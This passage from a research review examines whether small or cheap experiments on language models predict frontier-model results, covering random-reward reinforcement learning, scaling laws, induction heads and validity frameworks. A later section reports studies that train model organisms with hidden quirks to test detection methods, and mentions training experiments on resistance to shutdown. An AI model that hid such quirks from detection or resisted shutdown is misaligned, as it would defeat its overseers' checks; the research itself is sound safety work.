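This cast doubt on conclusions drawn from Qwen models alone. If random rewards add 21 points, a 20-point gain from a new training method may have nothing to do with the method's supposed mechanism. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on several model families. One early public replication of DeepSeek's reasoning training, by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), had started from the same Qwen model.

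Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits the relative change in a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but one at 1% can rise by only 0.2. Clipping therefore favours habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing code without running it, which rose in frequency from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the gains to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

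The gains might also come from contamination, if Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Both scored zero on a newer benchmark. When the team trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought reliable gains. Part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also came from formatting, because the untrained model scored much higher without the chat template used in the training runs.

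But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, though nearly all of that came from four of the eight runs. The effect of random rewards was erratic across twelve midtraining checkpoints, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

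Another of their experiments replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. Some runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training may therefore have made the model better at using skills it already had, or simply at presenting its answers. OLMo 2's midtraining data are public, so outsiders could run a data ablation to find which part makes a model respond this way, which they can't do with Qwen.

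Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. This is further evidence that models with the same starting score can differ greatly in how much they can learn from reinforcement learning.

### A narrow or a broad range of prompts

Clay and colleagues connect the effect of random rewards to the prompts used in training. A model samples its most probable responses most often, so those responses also receive most of the random rewards. If all the prompts are about mathematics and the model is usually right, training may make it more consistently right. Random rewards on prompts that cover a wide range of subjects reinforce many different responses, and the model's probabilities spread out.

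With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in the original study. With 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on one mathematics benchmark and declined on another. OLMo 3 did not benefit from either set. On 10,000 mixed prompts, the fine-tuned version's scores collapsed on every benchmark after about 400 steps. On 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

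Narrow prompts thus seem to confine the effect to one subject, and the model determines whether it is good or bad. But the narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller, so each prompt recurred far more often during training. Training on 10,000 mathematics prompts, or on 100 mixed ones, would separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the competing studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping.

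### Arithmetic puzzles and very small models

Using a program to generate new puzzles avoids the problem of leaked answers. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides code for training Qwen2.5 models on the number game Countdown, with a setup for a 3-billion-parameter model that needs only two graphics processors. For example, the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach a target of 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. However, testing a model on new puzzles doesn't show how much practice it had with similar ones in pretraining.

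Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, built on this code to find out why model families respond so differently to reinforcement learning. After identical training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends more often than Llama. When the team fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, but meaningless filler of the same length did not help.

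Llama also caught up after continual pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these habits and rewritten as worked solutions. A control text without the habits brought little improvement. To learn, a base model may therefore need a way of searching rather than the answer itself. The experimenters added the habits to Llama themselves, so this conclusion doesn't depend on knowing what was in Qwen's pretraining data, but it is based on Countdown, a game that rewards trial and error more than most tasks do.

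Much smaller models have their own technical problems. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five Pythia and SmolLM2 models with 70 to 410 million parameters on stories, news and Wikipedia text. The 15 runs took a total of about 16 GPU-hours. The reward came from a second model trained to score intact passages higher than ones that were cut short, shuffled or mismatched with their prompt.

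One common software setup froze the trainable weights, so the model never changed even though the run looked normal. A researcher could easily mistake this failure for a lack of coverage. Low-precision arithmetic also made some probability ratios exceed a million, and extreme rewards could make a model produce incoherent text. Haque and colleagues fixed all three faults before comparing models.

They conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale needs an informative reward and a fluent starting model, with a perplexity below 20. All the clear gains came from models below that threshold, but the team derived the threshold from the same 15 runs, and only three of the gains were statistically significant. On news articles, the reward stayed flat or fell for all five models, including three with a perplexity below 20, so the kind of text or the quality of the reward may matter as much as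 fluency.

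## Which shared phenomena should theories of deep learning explain?

Researchers have studied language models with chess puzzles, a film quotation, invented biographies and strings of brackets. Each team picks a task that suits its question, so theories built on different tasks are hard to compare. Theorists could instead agree on a set of observations that anyone can reproduce, and judge theories by how well they explain those observations.

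Other sciences have often developed this way. Jamie Simon gives the example of the gas laws in an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research. Chemists found simple relations between the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, which later helped lead to the idea that gases consist of bouncing molecules. It would have been much harder to start from molecules and guess that pressure was the quantity to study.

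*Puzzles of modern machine learning* (2019) gave theorists a list of puzzles and called it "neither comprehensive nor authoritative". In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) ask for a shared catalogue with good public code for each phenomenon, so that researchers don't have to recreate the phenomenon for each new paper.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

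In their April 2026 position paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they name it learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- Simple empirical laws describe some aggregate quantities, such as the loss.
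- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
- Some behaviours recur across very different networks and datasets.

The fourth line has an established practical use. Normally, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Maximal update parameterization rescales learning rates and initial weights according to width, so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the result for a large one.

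Simon and colleagues want theories to make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check. Their paper ends with ten open directions. One is to find solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning. A deep linear network's weights change nonlinearly during training, but the network can learn only linear functions of its input. A linearized network can learn nonlinear functions, but its training follows linear equations. Theorists have solved a few special cases with both kinds of nonlinearity, but have no general framework. Another direction is to develop a theory of natural data that identifies the few statistics of a dataset that determine what a network learns. Simon and colleagues also host a longer public list of open questions.

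The fifth line of evidence, universality, matters most for choosing shared phenomena. If many different systems behave alike, the cause probably lies in what they have in common, so a simple explanation may exist. For instance, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models also become more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve.

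However, Simon and colleagues cite work showing that the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on how similarity is measured, and they list the choice of measure as an open problem. Until researchers settle on a measure, a theory of converging representations has no agreed quantity to predict.

### What makes a good shared phenomenon?

The two position papers suggest four criteria, though neither sets them out as a list for choosing phenomena.

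| Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|
| It appears across many models | Stated by Simon and colleagues as a reason to expect a simple explanation |
| Researchers can measure it cheaply | Jeffares and van der Schaar count low cost as an advantage; Simon and colleagues ask for simple measurements |
| It has a number to predict | Inferred from Simon and colleagues' demand for quantitative theories |
| It separates rival theories | Inferred from both papers' emphasis on predictions that could prove false |

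Jeffares and van der Schaar also ask whether a phenomenon occurs in practical models. Grokking mostly does not. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later learns to handle new ones. Researchers have mainly seen this on small algorithmic datasets, and Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. They still see value in such edge cases as tests of general theories, but not as puzzles to solve for their own sake.

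### Power-law scaling of loss

A model's loss on unseen text falls roughly as a power law in the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the compute, as long as the other factors don't limit it. A theory should predict the exponent. The pattern holds across many tasks and architectures, and small models are enough to measure part of it.

Many theories predict a power law, so finding one does little to distinguish between them. Some attribute it to the number of dimensions along which the data vary, others to skills whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and others to networks storing more features than they have dimensions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which reports the random-walk experiments that Cagnetta and colleagues cite, challenges the popular view that the law comes from power laws already present in the data.

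The exponent is a harder test. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, $\gamma/(2\beta)$, predicted it well for two corpora, but covers only the effect of more data. They expect the formula to fail for shallow networks, which would be too slow to learn from long contexts. If they are right, the exponent depends on the network as well as the text.

Artificial text could provide a sharper test, because experimenters can independently vary how fast uncertainty about the next token decays ($\gamma$) and how fast correlations decay ($\beta$). For example, with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.3, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 1 should lower the exponent from 0.20 to 0.15. If it did, theories that attribute scaling to something else would have to explain that change too.

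### The edge of stability

The second candidate concerns the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss at every setting of the weights. The surface's sharpness is its curvature in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). If the surface is too sharp for the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley.

The threshold follows from a one-dimensional example. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}s x^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. Its gradient is $sx$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

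$$x \leftarrow x - \eta s x = (1 - \eta s)\,x$$

$x$ converges to the minimum if the sharpness $s$ is below $2/\eta$ and grows without limit if it is above. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.5. At 25, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so a starting value of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4.

In the 2021 experiments that Simon and colleagues describe, three architectures learned to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, using the entire training set for each step. Sharpness rose during training, then levelled off at or just above $2/\eta$ for each learning rate $\eta$ tested. The networks kept learning, although one might expect successful training to stay well below this threshold. This is a good shared phenomenon because it recurs across architectures, takes little compute to reproduce and can be compared with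 an exact number.

Theory explains the plateau in sharpness better than the rise that precedes it. Once sharpness passes the threshold, the weights swing back and forth across the valley with growing force. Because a real loss surface is not a perfect parabola, these swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Calculations based on this mechanism closely match the path of the weights in experiments. Theorists have also proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but nobody has a quantitative account of why it rises in realistic ones. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate allows the increase.

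The original result also doesn't carry over directly to language models. Computing each update on the full dataset would mean reading the whole corpus every time, so developers use small random batches, each with its own loss surface. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the sharpness of the full-dataset loss surface then doesn't necessarily settle near $2/\eta$, and that a fluctuating loss doesn't prove that training has reached the edge.

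In training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the full sharpness stays below $2/\eta$, but Batch Sharpness levels off at that value. Batch Sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss surface in the direction of that batch's gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap between the two measures. Language models usually train with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter. Simon and colleagues say that there is still no full theory of how random batches and adaptive optimizers affect the path of training. They also list the effect of sharpness on what a network learns as an open question.

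### The sudden formation of induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that in the original study, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text in the context window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.

Experimenters usually measure induction heads without labelled data, by giving the model a string of 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that token.

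Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when the score starts to rise. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of training tokens is about

$$N \approx 570{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. With a batch eight times as large, the heads appear after about 3.7 times as many tokens but fewer than half as many optimizer steps. How often pairs of tokens recurred in the text affected how steeply the score rose but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

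This formula is a fit to data, and no theory yet derives its exponents. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a minimal task in which 19 quantities fully describe training. When training could change only the three that make up the induction head, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster. This result explains how the mechanism can arise in an idealized network, but not when it will arise in a language model.

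*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined whether particular training examples trigger the change. The most influential examples were spread evenly through training, and the heads continued to develop even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples during the transition. The paper proposes that progress accumulates steadily until the model has seen enough tokens. But a fixed number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the number depends on the batch size in Aoyama and colleagues' formula.

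The phenomenon also lacks an agreed definition. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the ability appears at about 6 billion tokens in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Different methods may explain part of the gap, since Aoyama and colleagues look for the first bend in the score, while the other study looks for heads that pass a threshold. A theory that matches one estimate could therefore miss the other by a factor of seven.

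The attention heads that provide the induction ability also change during training. In OLMoE, a model in the OLMo family, the two heads with the strongest induction pattern when the ability was first measured had almost entirely lost that pattern by the end of training, and other heads had replaced them. A theory should therefore predict when the ability appears without assuming that any particular head will keep providing it.

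### Two objections to a shared list

A fixed list of phenomena may encourage theorists to fit the list. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate this with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded a network's weights and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance both in grokking and in double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more parameters. This is because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so small weights rarely round to a prime, and the count goes up as weights grow.

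As a remedy, they suggest asking what else a theory predicts. They recommend that researchers state hypotheses in advance, publish negative results and compare rival explanations directly. A theory is also harder to tailor to known results if it has no adjustable parameters, like Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, or if it explains several phenomena together. Explaining several together is part of the appeal of the hierarchical text generator that reproduced induction heads and two other mechanisms. The list of phenomena can also stay open, so that theorists could test a theory on phenomena added after they developed it.

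The other objection is that small systems may lack important behaviour. Simon himself says in the Imbue interview, "You won't see turbulence with a handful of particles." In Pythia, for example, only the larger models showed a clear link between how common a term was and accuracy. Small networks can also show behaviour that larger ones don't, such as forgetting rare tasks.

Researchers can start from phenomena seen in large models and look for the smallest system that shows them. In their checklist, Jeffares and van der Schaar ask researchers to identify both the simplest and the most complex settings in which a phenomenon occurs. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will probably fail in many small or handcrafted cases, in exchange for a simple account of large networks. In the near term, they hope to understand parts of a language model rather than the whole.

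This does not help with behaviour such as deception. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place the two furthest apart. Loss, sharpness and attention patterns all belong at the physics end. A broader list would need phenomena from post-training. One candidate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who saw a single answer format take over during reinforcement learning. This takes little compute to reproduce and is easy to measure, but it is hard for theory to explain because the dominant format changed with model size.

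## How can one judge whether a small system is faithful to a frontier model?

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a 150-million-parameter model was a good guide to whether one answer format would dominate in a larger model, but a poor guide to which format it would be. Calling the small model faithful or unfaithful would hide that difference. König and colleagues offer a more precise way to judge stand-ins, treating research on large models as a search for causal effects and working out how each inexpensive method of estimating an effect can go wrong.

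### The effect of changing a recipe

Let $\psi$ be a training recipe, $a$ a change to it, called the treatment, and $y$ an outcome such as a test score. The effect of the treatment for that recipe is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

Here $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change, $y(\emptyset)$ is the outcome without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random variation between runs.

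Suppose a developer is planning a 90-billion-parameter model and wants to know whether adding mathematical text to the pretraining data would raise its score on a reasoning test. The ideal experiment would train the model several times with the extra text and several times without it. If the average scores were 64 and 61, the effect would be 3 points. That is far too expensive at this size, so researchers might compare models with 1 billion parameters instead. König and colleagues use four kinds of validity, borrowed from the social sciences, to describe what could go wrong:

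- Statistical validity is about whether the measured difference is reliable. With one small model trained on the extra text and one without it, a 3-point gap could come from the random seed.
- Internal validity is about whether the treatment caused the difference. If the models with the mathematical text also trained for longer, the extra training might explain the gap.
- External validity is about whether the effect holds for the recipe of interest. The text might add 3 points at 1 billion parameters and nothing at 90 billion, perhaps because the larger model learns enough mathematics from ordinary web pages.
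- Construct validity is about whether the treatment and the measurement match the question. An experiment that fine-tunes a finished model on mathematics may find a real effect, but the developer asked about pretraining.

External and construct validity are easy to confuse, but König and colleagues separate them by asking whether the causal question has changed. Testing the same treatment and outcome on a smaller model changes the recipe but keeps the question, which puts external validity at risk. Replacing the treatment or the outcome may change the question, which would put construct validity at risk.

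### A smaller model

A small model with recipe $\psi'$ is a valid stand-in for the effect of $a$ on $y$ if

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$$

This is stricter than many decisions require. If the mathematical text costs nothing, the developer only needs to know whether it helps. König and colleagues also discuss effects that change predictably with model size, as the best learning rate usually does. Researchers can fit a trend to these effects and extend it to larger models. Neither approach works for a behaviour that appears only above a certain size if all the small models are below that size.

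Poor tuning can make a faithful small model look unfaithful. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Only 7.9% did at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers test a treatment on a small model at a single untuned setting, the result may depend mostly on that setting. The small model can then disagree with a large one even when the treatment's effect doesn't depend on size. Lourie and colleagues intend their tuning method for experiments that change the model, and they expect experiments on training data, like the one with mathematical text, to need different techniques.

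### A cheaper treatment

The best-documented problem with substituting a cheaper training method comes from privacy research. To measure how much private text a model leaks, researchers often fine-tune a model on the text for several passes, because pretraining is too expensive. But pretraining typically makes only about one pass over the corpus.

Leakage differs greatly between pretraining and fine-tuning. *SOFT* (2025) reports that most existing attacks do little better than guessing at which texts a pretrained model has seen. After three passes of fine-tuning, some attacks on Pythia models scored as high as 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) attributes the difference to fine-tuning's much smaller datasets and repeated passes. Repetition can't be the only cause, since the *SOFT* experiments found substantial leakage after a single pass.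 Timing probably matters too, because fine-tuning text comes last in training, while memorization of the Hubble passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

König and colleagues conclude that these experiments tend to overestimate how vulnerable a pretrained model is. A developer who relies on them might accept a worse model in return for unnecessary protection. This conclusion applies to text that appears once or a few times. But heavily duplicated text can leak from pretraining too, since Hubble's attacks were perfect on passages with 256 copies.

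Fine-tuning is also the right intervention to study for some questions. If a hospital plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, a fine-tuning experiment has good construct validity, even though the same experiment would mislead a pretraining team.

Studying pretraining directly doesn't guarantee internal validity, though. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), when membership inference attacks appear to succeed against pretrained models, the cause is often a difference between the seen and unseen texts, as in the test that split Wikipedia articles by date.

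### A cheaper measurement

Some researchers estimate a model's score on a full benchmark by testing it on a small part. König and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates fail for the best-performing models, which developers most want to identify.

Some studies measure the probabilities that models give to the right answers instead of accuracy. This is sometimes necessary because accuracy can fail to show improvement. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model in the Delphi suite, reports that accuracy on the suite's benchmarks stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations of training, even while the probabilities steadily improve. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities and converts them into accuracy with a curve fitted to other models, assuming that the new model will follow the same curve.

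The easiest measurement is the pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work that found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even with different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But in the example of mathematical text, the pretraining data do change. The extra text could improve reasoning while leaving the loss on general web pages unchanged or slightly worse.

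A study can use several substitutes at once, for instance by fine-tuning a small model and measuring its loss. Each substitute adds another way for the results to differ from those of a frontier model, and showing that one substitute matches what it replaces doesn't show that the others do.

### Every cheap strategy has a weak point

König and colleagues apply the same analysis to two strategies that avoid repeated training, and grade how seriously each strategy threatens each kind of validity. In words, their assessment comes to this:

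| Strategy | Statistical | Internal | External | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Good with enough runs | Good in a controlled experiment | Main threat: the effect may change with size or recipe | Usually unaffected |
| Cheaper treatments or measurements | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Main threat: the experiment may answer another question |
| Comparing published models | At risk, since few runs are well documented | Main threat: hidden causes and selective publication | At risk when pooling different families | Unaffected without substitutes |
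| Comparing texts or words within one run | Good with many of them | Threatened by interference and by differences between groups | An average may not fit any one text | No threat named |
| One run with a calculated baseline | At risk from approximations | Threatened by interference | At risk if inserted data alter the recipe | At risk from substitute treatments |

"Unaffected" means only that the strategy adds no new weakness. A badly run experiment on a small model can still fail on every count.

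Some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. This selective publication makes their choices look better than they are. A calculated baseline uses mathematics in place of a control group. For example, if an experimenter adds random noise to some of the training data, the experimenter can calculate that the expected similarity between the model's output and noise it never saw is zero.

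The table suggests combining strategies with different weaknesses. One team could pretrain small models with and without the mathematical text, which risks external validity, and another could add the text late in a large model's training, which risks construct validity. Agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than results from a second set of small models, but it would not be conclusive, because both could be wrong for different reasons.

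### Four tests of a stand-in

The framework describes threats but doesn't rank the evidence that a stand-in has avoided them. Studies offer four main kinds of evidence, given here from weak to strong:

1. The same behaviour appears in both systems.
2. The same internal mechanism produces it.
3. The same intervention has the same effect.
4. A number predicted from small systems turns out to be right at larger scale.

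This ordering is a synthesis that no single source proposes. It roughly ranks the tests by how hard they are for a poor stand-in to pass by luck.

### The same behaviour

Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Shen and colleagues' chess models but mostly did not raise their pass@16. Yue and colleagues had found much the same in far larger language models, so the chess models meet the behavioural test.

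*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls reproducing a phenomenon the weakest of three aims for a model, because one could in theory build a model to show nearly any behaviour. It gives more credit to a model that also captures phenomena its designers did not build in. The chess result meets this standard fairly well, since nobody designed the models to gain so little from extra attempts.

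Research on model organisms shows that matching behaviour can guarantee little. In AI safety, a model organism is a language model that researchers train to have some unusual behaviour so that they can test methods for detecting it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 model organisms from two base models of about a billion parameters. The behaviours were harmless, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They tuned the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

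How easily researchers could find the quirk from a model's internal activity still varied widely with the training method. It was often harder to find when the team had mixed the quirk into the base model's original post-training data than when they had added it afterwards by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the usual method and takes less compute. If naturally acquired behaviours resemble the mixed-in ones, tests on model organisms made by fine-tuning overstate how well detection methods work.

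Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two of the cake-baking models that both showed the false beliefs about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself. Across 19 of these models, one simple method of reading internal activity worked better on models that had retained more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores). Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare a model organism's knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and internal activity with those of its base model. They assume that a realistic organism stays close to its base model on general prompts, which may not hold for a model that acquired a bad habit over long training.

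Showing the behaviour is enough, though, when the claim is about how something could happen rather than how it actually happens. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) draw this distinction in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, using the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the model, two kinds of counter move around a grid, and a counter stays where it is if at least about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid still becomes segregated. The model doesn't resemble a city and can't show why any real city is segregated, but it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

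A toy network can also refute a claim that something is necessary. If someone argues that a network can't learn nested grammar without a built-in bias towards it, one credible counterexample seriously weakens the argument, whatever the size of the network. But a developer usually wants to know what a particular large model will do, and a possible explanation isn't enough for that.

### The same mechanism

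Rohweder and colleagues' 17-million-parameter models meet the mechanistic test, because the one trained on hierarchical text formed induction heads much as OLMo-1B did. This supports using the small models to study how induction heads form in OLMo-1B, but doesn't establish whether the same holds for a frontier model.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to define when a model and its target share a mechanism. Suzuki and Sugawara use a criterion called 3M++, which has two parts. First, the model must take the same kind of input as its target, perform the relevant task and predict the target's pattern of behaviour. Second, researchers must be able to map the model's internal activity onto the target's with the same kind of transformation that relates one individual's brain to another's. Image-recognition networks are the standard example. They make errors similar to those of people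 and other primates, and their lower, middle and higher layers best predict activity in successive stages of the visual system.

In neural networks, differences between random seeds are the natural counterpart to differences between individuals. One could first measure how well a simple mapping relates two runs of the same large model, then test whether the same kind of mapping relates the small model to the large one. Without the first measurement, it is hard to say what counts as a good match.

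A comparison between a small and a large language model should include an untrained network as a control, because a match could come from the architecture or the text rather than from training. Suzuki and Sugawara describe a study in which language models predicted people's brain activity during reading, and even untrained models did so to some extent. A later analysis found that simple properties such as sentence length and word position explained much of the success.

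### The same response to an intervention

Two networks can contain the same mechanism but depend on it to different degrees. For example, a large network may compensate for the loss of an attention head that a small network can't do without. Developers mostly want to know what will happen if they change something, so making the same change in both systems is more informative than checking whether they share a mechanism.

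de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, did this with an idea from Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude: a behaviour generalizes better if training includes the reason for it as well as examples. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

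The intervention worked in the same direction in a much smaller model, but a control weakens the case that it worked for the same reason. When de la Fuente and Conmy replaced the explanation with a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they do not know why. Their explanation was also only one sentence long and much simpler than the texts used to train Claude. Two further experiments, on concern for animals and resistance to shutdown, used training responses with fuller reasoning, and the versions with more explicit reasons again had stronger effects.

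In these results, the effects have the same direction in the small system and the frontier model. König and colleagues' condition for a small model requires the effects to be equal in size, which nobody can check here because the behaviours and measurement scales differ.

### A number predicted in advance

Predicting a number is a stricter test of a small system than predicting the direction of an effect, because a poor stand-in would guess the direction correctly half the time but would rarely get the number right. Before training the largest Delphi model, with 25 billion parameters, Marin registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast, based on smaller models that took 300 times less compute than the large run, was within 0.2% of the result.

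*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used backtesting, a weaker approach that "predicts" an already known result from smaller models. Its forecasts of the largest Pythia model's success rate on one benchmark were useful only if the smaller models came within about a factor of 100 of that model's compute.

Such forecasts usually assume that the loss falls with compute $C$ as

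$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent $\alpha$ matters more the further one extrapolates. If $\alpha$ is wrong by 0.005, the forecast of the loss above the floor is off by about 1% after a tenfold increase in compute, 3% after a 300-fold increase and 5% after a 10,000-fold increase. Errors in the estimated floor come on top of this. These figures also assume that the same curve continues, whereas a change in the data or the optimizer can produce a different curve.

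The Delphi forecast reached $10^{23}$ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 380 times as many, so forecasting even that model would require extrapolating at least as far again.

A forecast can also be accurate without showing a developer which of two recipes is better. Marin predicted the outcome of one recipe, whereas a treatment effect is the difference between two outcomes. *DataDecide* (2025) notes that a low forecasting error doesn't show whether the error is small enough to pick the better training dataset. If the loss is about 2.5, an error of 0.2% is 0.005. If adding mathematical text lowered the loss by 0.003, two forecasts of that accuracy could rank the recipes with and without it in the wrong order, unless their errors happened to cancel.

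The most convincing evidence would therefore combine the last two tests: predict a difference between two recipes, then check it with large runs of both. Allen-Zhu's comparison of models with and without Canon layers came close, but the small tasks predicted only the direction of the difference.

### Faithful for which claim?

König and colleagues define the validity of a small model relative to a treatment, an outcome and a target recipe. If any of the three changes, validity has to be shown again. A claim of faithfulness should also specify how close the match has to be, since a small model can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. The claim has to be specific enough to test, which "the chess models are faithful to language models" is not. Shen and colleagues checked a more specific claim at one billion parameters, that a lower pretraining loss leads to a higher score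 after reinforcement learning in language models, as it does in the chess models.

Brain researchers face a similar problem when they replace a detailed simulation of neurons with a simpler model. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) distinguishes whether the simpler model preserves specified properties of the detailed simulation from whether it reproduces signals measured in real brains. A simpler model can preserve those properties and still fail to reproduce the signals, because the detailed simulation rests on assumptions that may be wrong.

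Open models such as OLMo and Pythia correspond to the detailed simulation. They are more realistic than a 17-million-parameter network, but they are still stand-ins for frontier models. Even if a study shows that a small network behaves like OLMo-1B, it needs separate evidence that OLMo-1B behaves like a frontier model.

No number of small experiments can supply that second link. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of up to 134 million, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for a final test. This is good practice, and it shows that the law extends to a model eight times as large as any in the fit. But many curves agree up to 268 million parameters and diverge beyond that. König and colleagues say that only further experiments at larger scale can verify that an effect is predictable across scale.

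Theory can help by giving a reason to expect a particular curve, as it does for the rules that carry learning rates from small networks to wide ones. Agreement between small systems with different architectures and training data can also help, because it makes a result less likely to be specific to one of them. Both make a finding more likely to transfer, but neither is a substitute for testing it in the large run.

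Small experiments are better at exposing bad stand-ins for a frontier model than at confirming good ones. For example, a few small training runs might show that mathematical text helps at 100 million parameters, does nothing at 300 million and hurts at a billion. If these differences persist with careful tuning and repeated seeds, there is no good reason to assume that the result at 100 million holds for a frontier model.

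## How often do small-scale findings hold at larger scale?

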